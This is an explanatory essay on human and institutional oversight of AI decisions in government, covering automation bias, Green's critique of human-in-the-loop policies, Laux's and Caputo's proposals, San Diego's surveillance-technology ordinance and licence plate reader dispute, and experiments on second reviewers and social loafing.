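# External Oversight and Layered Review of AI Decisions

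## Why a single human reviewer often fails, and what is proposed instead

Front-line review is a person's check of an individual AI output before it takes effect. Layered review adds further checks, called layers, from inside or outside the organisation that uses or builds the AI system. External oversight is the part of layered review done by a body that the organisation does not control, such as a court, a regulator or an outside auditor. Legislators in many countries have made front-line review a central safeguard on automated decisions by public bodies. But researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence that reviewers miss errors they are there to catch, and much of the case for further layers rests on that evidence.

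In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for housing support. The agency's system counts a large March payment in her bank records as regular income and predicts that she earns too much to qualify. It sends a caseworker a recommendation to refuse, with an income figure and a draft letter. The payment was a one-off payment of child maintenance arrears, which the scheme's rules disregard. A document on page nine of her file explains this. The caseworker has fifty files to close in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves nine minutes for each. He reads the recommendation, sees that the income figure exceeds the limit and accepts it, and the refusal goes out under his name.

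On paper, a person made that decision. Several things could have kept him from catching the mistake, and they need different remedies.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. The caseworker made a commission error by following a wrong recommendation that the file contradicted. He would have made an omission error if the system had passed a bad claim without warning and he had let it through for that reason. The bias long predates current AI and is well known in aviation research. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes it as chiefly a matter of misplaced attention. The causes it lists from the psychological literature include tiredness, workload, task complexity, screen design, and whether the reviewer is accountable for the result. Training reduces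 the bias but does not remove it, according to the research reviewed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022).

The European Union's AI Act names only one psychological bias, automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly the company that develops it, to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch, because the provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer (in the invented case, the benefits agency) sets the caseload and the working conditions. They also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty just by issuing a notice. A measure that makes overseers too wary could also lead them to discount sound outputs, which would harm the people whose cases the system had got right.

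Even a caseworker without any such bias would have failed for lack of time. Nine minutes may be enough to read a summary, but it is hardly enough to read a whole file, find the document on page nine and look up the rule on maintenance. Tom Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, writes in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that an override provides little assurance if nobody can use it in the time available. Warning the caseworker about automation bias would not solve this problem, but giving him twenty files instead of fifty might.

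He might also lack the competence to catch this error, which requires knowing the benefit rules and having some idea of how the system classifies payments and where it tends to go wrong. Green draws on an old argument about the "ironies of automation". Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, at least in some respects, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether someone else's prediction is sound can be harder than making one's own. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning might not help, because in several of the experiments Green cites they led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong.

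Incentives can also weaken review. Accepting the refusal takes the caseworker one click, while rejecting it may take much more work. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to screen reports of child neglect, has required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Such a rule may well discourage careless overrides, and Green lists it among the mechanisms that researchers should evaluate. But it also makes agreement the easier choice for a tired employee with a quota. Reviewers further from the decision have different incentives. An auditor who hopes to be hired again, for example, has a reason to go easy on the client.

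### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms to find out what lawmakers expect of people like the caseworker. Twenty-three were enacted or proposed laws, eight were policy guidance, and the other ten concerned risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, on the model of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's recommendations. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, which in practice means a reviewer who can overrule the system, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information.

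Green's main finding is that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is the easiest to get round, because any nominal human involvement, such as the caseworker's click, technically exempts a decision from the ban. Many of these laws also let a person request human review after an automated decision, but that leaves the work to someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know the right exists.

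Green's evidence on discretion includes research on live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. In several American jurisdictions, by contrast, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They have also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the seven policies defines "meaningful" input, and the evidence on its components is poor.

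These findings differ in strength. The London figure measures error directly, because a face match is either right or wrong. It is harder to tell whether a judge was wrong to detain someone, because a risk score leaves out things a judge has to consider, as Green points out. The racial disparity at equal scores is more troubling for defenders of discretion, since it suggests that overrides can introduce their own bias.

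Green also finds that when institutions require human oversight, the promise of it makes a faulty system look safe enough to use and shifts the blame for failures to front-line staff. His example of false comfort is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. If the score may not change a sentence, there is no reason to consult it, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries about its accuracy remain.

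In one example of shifted blame, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could certainly have investigated better, but they had not chosen to buy the system or to deploy it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. Green concludes that the people who made those choices, along with the vendors, bear more of the responsibility.

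### More recent evidence, and a case where review helped

Four years later, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) were no more confident about front-line review. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which followed a 2025 seminar, brings together twenty specialists in computing, psychology, law and related fields. On their reading of the literature, overseers can fail to notice wrong outputs, fail to intervene effectively when they do notice, and introduce errors and biases of their own. They consider the most critical case to be one where a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so, because this creates an illusion of control. This concern is close to Green's point about blame.

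They also define success more strictly. A person may take over when the AI system fails, which they call handover. A person may detect and correct its errors, as the caseworker should have done. Or the person and the system together may do better than either alone, which requires the reviewer to leave good outputs in place as well as fix bad ones. A catch rate is the share of wrong decisions sent to a reviewer that the reviewer detects, so it doesn't count correct decisions the reviewer changes to wrong ones. A caseworker who catches ten wrong refusals but turns twelve correct decisions into wrong ones has a respectable catch rate and has made the agency's decisions worse.

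Some reviewers do well. Allegheny County's screening tool predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and staff see the score when they decide which reports to investigate. A 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which Green cites as an exception to most of his evidence, found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. One plausible reason is that they have information the score lacks, whereas the caseworker in the invented example was looking at the system's own summary. The result is several years old and comes from one county, but it is evidence against the view that front-line review is always a formality.

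Changing the design of the review process may also help. In some experiments, joint performance improved when reviewers recorded a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Green accepts that such work could raise the best performance that human oversight can reach, but he doubts that it can remove the problem. Gaube and colleagues hold that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood. For now, the share of errors reviewers catch on one task is a weak guide to the share they will catch on another, so an agency that wants to know how good its own reviewers are has to test them.

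### Laux's two degrees of oversight and six principles

Green's critique covers human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces an output. It leaves open whether checks further from the decision work better. His own remedy, which requires public approval before an agency may use an algorithm at all, is outside front-line review. In 2024, Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute supplied terms for these other checks.

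First-degree oversight, in Laux's terms, is human involvement that can change a decision while it is being made. A doctor who weighs a diagnostic suggestion exercises it, and so does the caseworker. Developers can too, for instance by setting the fraud score above which a bank's system blocks a payment. Second-degree oversight is review that can only correct a decision afterwards, such as an audit or an appeal. It can have several layers. At Meta, human moderators decide whether some posts stay up, and a separate Oversight Board hears appeals against the results.

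A tribunal may have the time and independence that the caseworker lacked, but by the time it rules, the woman refused housing support has gone months without the money. Laux argues that overseers of both degrees can lack competence and have bad incentives, though the details differ. For example, an auditor of a hospital's AI system may need advanced statistics more than a medical degree.

His answer is to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail or misbehave. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, through elections, courts and divided powers. Laux reduces Sztompka's longer list to six principles:

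- Justification. Institutions should show that their overseers can do the job, preferably by testing them. This is easier where the goal is to avoid injuries than where people disagree about what a fair outcome is.
- Periodical mandates. Auditors should rotate, so that none comes to depend on a single client.
- Collective decisions. Several people are harder to corrupt than one, and a diverse group may cancel out individual errors. Groups can also amplify the errors of their members, so the voting rules matter.
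- Limited competence of institutions. "Competence" here means legal powers. No oversight body should accumulate too many of them, and bodies with comparable technical skill should be able to check one another.
- Justiciability and accountability. People whom a decision harms should have a route to a court, a complaints body or an appeal.
- Transparency. Outsiders need to see how the oversight works, because nobody can contest a check that is invisible.

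The principles can conflict. Rotation protects an auditor's independence, but an auditor who has spent two years learning how one developer's systems fail takes that knowledge away when the mandate ends, and the successor starts again. Periodical mandates therefore interrupt the expertise that justification requires. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence, and leaves the balance to each institution. The six principles come from democratic theory and were developed mainly for public bodies. They identify what might go wrong with a layer of review, but only evidence from working systems can show how many bad decisions a layer prevents.

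### The UK committee's report of September 2026

Legislators have since taken up doubts about front-line review. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, after an inquiry with ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Crick quotes the committee's statement that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee wanted reviewers of automated outcomes to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in time.

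This is hard for the caseworker, who saw the system's recommendation before the facts. To meet the committee's standard, he might need to see the file first and the recommendation afterwards, much as in the experiments with preliminary decisions, and that would take longer than nine minutes.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. This resembles the shift of blame that Green described from an agency's leaders to its staff, but it occurs between developer and deployer. The committee's remedies go well beyond better reviewers. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations among the report's 59 numbered findings, including prior approval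 for high-risk systems and an independent regulator with the power to take systems off the market. The government had two months to reply, and the campaign group Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments. The committee relied on testimony and did not measure reviewers' performance, so its report matters more as a political judgment on front-line review than as new evidence about it.

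### Questions for comparing the checks

The proposals range from a second reviewer in the same office to a national regulator. It helps to compare them by who does the checking and whether that person has the knowledge and time the caseworker lacked.

The checker's independence matters just as much, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and its caseworkers catch 40 of those. A second reviewer with the same catch rate, whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, would find 24 of the remaining 60 and leave 36. If the second reviewer reads the same summary and stops at the same income figure, nearly all 60 go uncaught. Errors that several reviewers overlook for the same reason are called shared misses, and they can make an extra layer of review almost worthless. Independence also depends on who appoints the checker, who pays,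 and who can end the arrangement.

A layer of review can directly correct only the decisions it examines. An appeal body sees only the cases of people who appeal. An auditor who samples one file in a hundred doesn't correct the other ninety-nine, but may notice that the system miscounts maintenance arrears for everyone who receives them, an error that a caseworker handling one file at a time would probably miss.

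Finding a problem is of little use without the power to act on it. Some oversight bodies can only publish recommendations. A tribunal might reverse one refusal but have no authority over the software that produced it, while a regulator might be able to order the agency to switch the software off.

Every layer of review also takes time, and the delay sometimes falls on people outside the organisation. If a second check delays each housing decision by three weeks and changes one in five hundred, 499 of every 500 applicants wait three more weeks for the same answer.

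## Approval before use: Green's proposal, Canada's directive and San Diego's ordinance

Checking an AI system before an agency starts using it can protect everyone the system would later assess, and it causes one delay at the start instead of a delay in every case. In the invented housing case, testing the system on a few dozen old files containing maintenance arrears might have revealed the fault before it harmed any applicant. Green proposes this kind of check, which he calls institutional oversight, as a remedy for weak front-line review.

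### Green's two stages

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision and how staff would work with it. Green wants "red lines" that immediately rule out applications such as facial recognition and predictive policing (software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them), because he accepts the argument that they are unjust no matter how accurate they become.

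For everything else, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision needs. Deciding whether a payment counts as income needs little because the scheme's rules settle it, while deciding whether a child is safe at home needs a great deal because officials must balance conflicting goals in a case that no rule anticipated. The agency also has to establish how trustworthy the algorithm is, which Green judges by its performance in tests, not by staff opinion. The tests should show that its predictions are accurate and fair for the specific task, and outsiders should be able to see the source code, the training data and how the developers built the system. Testing should be more demanding when a wrong prediction would do more harm.

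Green combines discretion and trustworthiness in a table. The rules below are his, and the examples are invented.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, and the algorithm plays a part only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. Example: adding up a housing applicant's income with software that miscounts one-off payments. | People decide alone. Example: deciding whether to take a child into care, where the only tool available is a vendor's secret, untested risk score. |
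| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or with some supervision. Example: working out the yearly rise in a pension from a published formula. | People decide, and the algorithm plays a part only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. Example: sentencing with the help of an open, well-tested score for the risk of reoffending. |

For the housing system, Green would by default have staff work without the software until a study shows that it improves their results. He would apply the same default to sentencing, even with a very good risk score, because a judge has to consider more than the chance of reoffending. In the pension example, too much human involvement could make decisions worse, since a clerk who redoes the sum may well add a mistake. Green treats the four cells as the ends of two scales, and many real systems will fall between them.

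An agency that wants staff and software to work together must then show by experiment that they can. Green suggests first running a cheap online study with members of the public, to find out how the collaboration fails, and then testing the people who would do the job. The housing agency, for example, could give forty caseworkers the same set of past files, with wrong recommendations planted in some of them, and allow nine minutes per file. If the caseworkers made no better decisions with the recommendations than without them, the agency could not adopt the system. Green would presume that human oversight fails until an agency proves otherwise. Writing in 2022, he found no policy that required such a test.

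An arrangement that works in the laboratory may not work as well in practice. Green notes that judges' use of algorithms can change over time and that practitioners' reactions depend on local details. He therefore wants agencies to keep monitoring the arrangement after launch, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or a democratically accountable body decides whether the project goes ahead. For cities, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval, after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he would adapt "notice and comment", the American procedure in which an agency announces a proposed regulation, takes comments from the public and explains how the final version responds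 to them. He also expects this stage to widen the question of blame after a failure, so that people ask why the agency's leaders adopted the system and not only why a caseworker missed an error.

Laux likes much of this plan, but he warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty about contested values. An experiment can show how often caseworkers catch a miscounted payment, because the rules determine the correct amount. Suppose instead that the agency uses an algorithm to rank families waiting for a flat, and reports that reviewers corrected 80% of unfair rankings. Someone first had to decide which rankings were unfair, and people disagree about whether a family with a disabled child should come before one that has waited six years. The percentage alone would not reveal that choice. Green's second stage gives the public a chance to dispute it, but only if the agency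 discloses it in the report.

### A proposal for auditing US government AI

Notice and comment can be very slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of the American limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number recently took three years and required processing 700,000 comments. The US government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI by federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact". Putting only those 445 through the full procedure would still take years, and many of the systems would have changed in the meantime.

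Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they rely on in making rules or deciding cases. It would record the system's purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses and later changes, in more detail where the stakes are higher. Audit units inside each agency would set the requirements and check that staff had met them. Caputo accepts that these units may lack independence, or may share the blind spots of the teams they review and so miss the same problems.

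He would therefore add auditors from outside the agency's hierarchy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, and the inspectors general, who investigate individual departments, could assess whether the internal audits were adequate, although they would need more technical expertise. A central reviewer would concentrate on systems that affect many people or strongly influence serious decisions, such as whether to refuse benefits. Caputo suggests giving this role to the White House office that already reviews major regulations, or to a new unit in the president's budget office. Such a reviewer could notice the same fault in several agencies. But it would answer to the same president as the agencies, so it might be a weak check on a project the president favoured.

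Green's plan requires public approval before any high-stakes system is used. Caputo's relies more on the courts. If an agency had followed a defined audit regime, including independent verification, judges would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable, though challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw. Judges would not need to understand machine learning, but they would act only after someone had sued, when the system might already have harmed many people. Caputo's plan partly addresses Laux's worry, because agencies would have to disclose the value choices in a system, such as which errors to tolerate, and explain how they made those choices.

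One objection is that the proposal adds paperwork to a government already slowed by it. Caputo replies that auditors could reuse and automate many of their tests, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Only a trial in working agencies could show whether this is right, and he concedes that if the cost grows just as fast, the dossier will be one more layer of procedure and the proposal will have failed.

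Similar proposals exist for the judiciary. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) argues that judges may not have full control over the AI systems they use and should not carry the responsibility alone. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies for those systems.

### Canada's directive

Canada already had part of Green's first stage in place when he wrote. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal agencies. The 2021 version, which Green surveyed, required an agency using a high-risk system to have a person intervene during the process and make the final decision. Green also counts Canada among the governments that require an impact assessment covering accuracy and fairness.

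An assessment of that kind covers much of what Green means by trustworthiness. By his account, though, the policies of the time left out most of the rest of his plan, because they did not consider how much discretion a decision needed, require tests of people working with the algorithm, or make adoption depend on public approval. A Canadian agency could therefore assess its software, assign an official to make the final decision and start using it without learning how many errors that official would catch. The duty to involve a person applied to high-risk systems, so agencies had to rely on front-line review where its failures would do the most harm.

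### San Diego's queue of 300 technologies

San Diego provides a closer test of Green's second stage. In August 2022 the city council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance. It responded to controversy over the city's undisclosed use of streetlight cameras, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026).

A department that wants a new tool first decides whether it counts as surveillance technology. If it does, staff write a report on its likely impact and a policy for its use, hold community meetings and send the documents to the Privacy Advisory Board, a volunteer panel that has 90 days to respond and can only advise. The council then votes. According to a City of San Diego summary of the ordinance, the council can approve a tool only if it concludes that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the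 proposal safeguards civil rights and liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective. The council also reconsiders approved tools every year.

San Diego's ordinance is a test of only the public approval part of Green's plan. It covers drones and internet search engines as well as AI, and it does not require the council to consider whether staff can spot a system's errors.

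The ordinance also applied to tools the city already had. Departments had one year to get them approved and could keep using them in the meantime. According to a July 2023 staff report cited by StateScoop, more than 300 technologies needed review. The police department alone used more than 70 of them, according to Times of San Diego. To finish in a year, the board and the council would have had to handle almost six a week. Three months before the deadline, no tool had completed the process, GovTech reported, and officials wanted to avoid a citywide shutdown of critical tools.

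In July 2023 the council voted unanimously to move the deadline to September 2026. It also narrowed the definition of surveillance technology to exclude seemingly harmless items, according to KPBS (2023). A member of the coalition that had campaigned for the ordinance objected that its whole point was to acknowledge possible harms from the first day.

The council made larger changes in January 2024, by six votes to two. The majority called the ordinance an inefficient work in progress, as Axios (2024) reported, and complained that it covered things like key-card access to city buildings, which affected only employees. The amendments removed the board's power to review security cameras at public facilities and a police database that holds information on warrants, according to Courthouse News. The mayor's office had also wanted to cut the board's review time from 90 days to 60, but the council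 refused after board members testified that they could not work that fast.

Dropping key cards was reasonable, since the public had little at stake in them. Council member Sean Elo-Rivera was more worried about another amendment, which concerned software added to technology the council had already approved. He told colleagues that software which "supercharges" an approved tool was "super concerning". He voted against the package, KPBS (2024) reported.

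By July 2026, two months before the new deadline, 24 technologies in about 11 departments remained on the list, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). The council had narrowed the definition and added exemptions along the way, so the fall from more than 300 to 24 does not show how many tools anyone examined.

### The licence plate readers

The city's most disputed new tool was a network of about 500 automated licence plate readers, cameras that record the plates of passing cars so that police can search for where a car has been. The police proposed them together with new camera-equipped streetlights. In 2023 the board advised the council to reject both because the police had left out critical information that the ordinance required, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023).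 The council approved the plate readers anyway, by six votes to three, and on 29 September 2023 the city signed a contract for the system, which came from a company called Flock Safety. The plate readers went through the process about a year after the ordinance passed, while hundreds of existing tools were still waiting.

Two years later, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board went further. In its November 2025 *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Amended 2025* (2025), it advised the council to stop using the plate readers until the police had improved their annual report on them, and stated that both Flock and the police were breaking the ordinance. A week later, a council committee voted unanimously to disregard this advice, according to 10News. In December the full council renewed permission for 54 police technologies, approving the plate readers by five votes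 to three, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025).

The amendment that had troubled Elo-Rivera soon looked important. In spring 2026 it emerged that the police had signed a contract for Flock Nova, software that can connect plate records with other personal information, without going to the board. They argued that Nova only analysed data from technology the council had already approved, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). The board's chair asked for a formal role in deciding what counts as surveillance, which the ordinance leaves to the department that wants the tool. Caputo's plan addresses a similar gap by requiring an agency to give notice and update its dossier whenever a change to an AI system significantly affects the system's results, its reasoning or the people it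 covers. Connecting plate records with other personal information could well meet that test.

The council reversed itself in November 2026, after news came out that the police department's internal affairs unit had used the readers to track one of the department's officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. The department replied that investigating specific allegations of misconduct was an authorised use, and that it had used the readers in six such investigations. The council president brought the annual review forward from December, and the council voted unanimously to withdraw permission for the readers, according to *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract, turn off ALPR cameras* (2026), a report by the local station NBC 7 reposted by the campaign group PANA. The council also voted five to two to withdraw permission for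 the camera-equipped streetlights, and renewed dozens of other police technologies. Three members who had supported the readers in 2025 changed sides, one in October and the other two after the news about the tracking.

The board can't take much direct credit for this. It had advised against the readers in 2023 and 2025, and the council had overruled it both times. Public opposition and evidence of a particular misuse seem to have changed more votes than the board's reports did. But the annual review required the council to vote on the readers again, so members who had changed their minds could act within weeks.

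### Which delays changed anything

The longest delay, the three extra years for existing tools, achieved the least. Departments kept using the tools while the public waited for them to be reviewed. The extension did spare the city an abrupt shutdown, and it gave the council time to remove trivial items from the queue. A narrower definition at the start might have kept those items out without the delay.

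Some of the trouble over the plate readers in 2023 came from a badly designed rule. During the review, board members asked to see the contract with the supplier. The police said they had none, which was true because the ordinance barred them from seeking one until the board had finished its review. Hofer (2023), who chairs the equivalent commission in Oakland and had advised on San Diego's oversight, points out in *San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board Needs a Re-Set* that the police had more than two years to suggest changes to the draft but didn't suggest any.

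The yearly reports produced more. In 2025 the police had to correct their report on the plate readers. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report* (2025) acknowledges that the department had left out, by mistake, that other Californian police forces could look at San Diego's data for a short time after the system started. The report also records that the department had stopped sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies. It did so after guidance from California's justice department, so the change cannot be credited to the city's own process. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board also criticized the quality of the reports. In April 2025 its *San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025) found that the police measured the usefulness of their tools in limited and inconsistent ways. The council needs such measures to judge whether a tool's benefits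 outweigh its costs.

The annual review also had a modest effect in December 2025. The council voted to renew the existing plate-reader system, but a council memo the next day included a request for the police to look for other suppliers. The reasons given were changes at the federal level and residents' worries about data safety (City of San Diego, 2025).

San Diego's experience suggests that approval before use is more useful when it expires. When the council approved the readers in 2023, it could not have known how the police would use them in internal investigations. Green proposes monitoring after launch for a similar reason, though he does not say that permission should lapse. However, police cameras attract organised opponents, and dozens of people came to speak at the 2025 hearing. A system that calculates housing support would probably draw far fewer speakers, and a council that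 hears no complaints may renew it every year without looking closely.

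## A second reviewer: monitoring experiments and the EU's two-person rule

Approval before use happens once, or at best once a year. The rest of the time, it is up to the people who review individual cases to catch the system's errors. An organisation that wants to catch more of them can have a second person read each case. The benefit depends mainly on how many errors the second reviewer catches that the first one missed.

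If E errors reach two reviewers in turn, E × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) of them remain, where c₁ is the first reviewer's catch rate and c₂ is the second reviewer's catch rate on the errors the first one missed. Someone who catches 40% of errors alone may well catch a smaller share as the second reviewer, because the errors the first reviewer missed are likely to be harder to catch than average.

Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases and its system gets 500 of them wrong. A first reviewer who catches 40% of the errors leaves 300. A second reviewer who catches 40% of those leaves 180, while one who catches 10% leaves 270. Nobody knows which cases contain the errors, so the second reviewer has to read all 10,000. At five minutes a case, that takes 833 hours, or about 7 hours for each extra error caught at the 40% rate and 28 hours at the 10% rate.

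Even 28 hours of staff time might be justified to spare someone a wrongful refusal of housing support. But the agency could also give the same 833 hours to the first reviewer, who would then have five more minutes for every case. If the extra time raised that reviewer's catch rate from 40% to 46%, it would do as much good as adding the weaker second reviewer. To match the stronger one, the rate would have to reach 64%.

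### How two reviewers come to miss the same errors

Two reviewers who never talk to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would catch 70% of the easier half of the 500 errors and 10% of the harder half. Each still catches 40% overall, but about 22 of the easy errors and 203 of the hard ones get past both reviewers. That leaves 225 errors instead of 180, and the second reviewer has caught only a quarter of what the first one missed.

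*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a general formula for this, building on software reliability research from the 1980s. The share of errors that gets past a pair equals the product of their miss rates plus the covariance between them. The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both. In the example, the product is 0.36 and the covariance is 0.09, so 45% of the errors get past both. The paper reports no new experiment and applies the formula to software that writes code and software that tests it, but the algebra is the same for two caseworkers.

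Ghanem cites some evidence that an agency using a different AI model as the second reviewer may still have shared misses. In one 2026 experiment, programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would have. A majority vote among five of them gave less than half the improvement that independent programs would have given. Another team found that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Mixing models still helps. In a further experiment, a vote among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Ghanem advises measuring independence for each pair of checkers, because products from different companies may have been trained on the same data.

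### Skitka's pairs in a flight simulator

In research for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka tested the value of a second person. Her study, which she describes in *Automation*, involved 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. An automated aid announced these events and recommended what to do. Participants knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

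The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong directives. A second person made no significant difference to either number. If the partners' errors had been unrelated, pairs would have missed only about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong directives. With 48 solo performers and 48 pairs, a difference that large would probably have shown up, although a small benefit could have gone undetected.

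The set-up gave the second person little chance to help. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to speak up, and an ignored gauge went back to normal after ten seconds. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for navigation and radio duties. This is a better model of a supervisor who signs off colleagues' decisions between other tasks than of a second reviewer who studies each file alone. The participants were students in a simulator, but Skitka reports that a parallel study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

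Training reduced the number of wrong directives people followed more than adding a second person did. Participants who learned only that they could check the aid's directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those who learned that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, which learned about the two kinds of error people make with automated aids and how to prevent them, followed 2.59. Displaying the word "Verify" next to each directive had no effect, and none of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. Explaining specific errors costs much less than a second salary, but even the best-trained group still followed more than two of the six wrong directives.

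### Less effort when a colleague is also checking

Skitka's study counted errors, so it could not show whether the partners had engaged in social loafing, the drop in effort when people share responsibility for a task. One explanation for social loafing is that people try only as hard as they expect will affect the result, and a capable partner makes their own contribution seem less necessary.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), at the Technical University of Berlin, measured effort directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant control room. Among other tasks, participants monitored an automated system that diagnosed 144 reaction chambers one after another. They could check each diagnosis by opening two readings. Some worked alone. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the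 same chambers and that only the team's result would count.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Over the 48 minutes, solo participants gradually checked slightly more, while those with partners checked slightly less. Two partners together covered 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person working alone.

By a rough estimate from these figures, the pairs would have covered about 137 diagnoses if both partners had worked as hard as the solo participants and had skipped the same diagnoses only by chance. At their reduced effort, with the same chance overlap, they would have covered about 119, slightly fewer than the 125 they managed. So the pairs lost most of their advantage because each partner did less, and there is no sign that partners tended to skip the same diagnoses.

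The automated system in that experiment never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments that also counted how many failures people found. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the combined team did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and two of them together found more failures than one person.

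A second reviewer can still help even if each person catches 25% fewer errors when working in a pair. If one person working alone catches a share c of the errors, two partners who each catch 0.75c, and whose misses are independent, together catch 1 − (1 − 0.75c)². This is more than the solo reviewer catches whenever c is below 8/9, or about 89%. For example, if a solo reviewer catches 40%, each partner catches 30% and the pair catches 51%.

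So loafing alone can explain Cymek's result only if the solo monitors caught nearly nine failures in ten. If they caught fewer, either the partners also missed some of the same failures or the experiments were too small to detect the gain. Solo monitors could plausibly catch that many in these simulations, because opening two readings is easy for anyone who tries. Cymek and colleagues note that in earlier studies with similar tasks, solo participants checked so thoroughly that a pair could do little better.

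Reviewing benefit files is harder. If a solo reviewer catches only 40% of errors, each partner's catch rate would have to fall by about 44% before the pair did no better than one person. Loafing would still waste much of the second salary, but the greater danger in such an office is probably that both reviewers will miss the same errors.

Larger teams may do worse still. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, teams of two or three are more reliable than a single operator, but larger teams eventually become less reliable than one person.

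### Checking after someone else

Second reviewers often work after the first and can see the first verdict. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022, with pairs who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a later article from the Berlin group, summarises their finding that second checkers who saw that the first made almost no mistakes checked less often over time. They so missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

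In the 2023 article's own experiment, 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other checked boards after a robot had apparently marked the defects, although the researchers had prepared the marks themselves. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session and then left out five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while people following the robot found 3.3.

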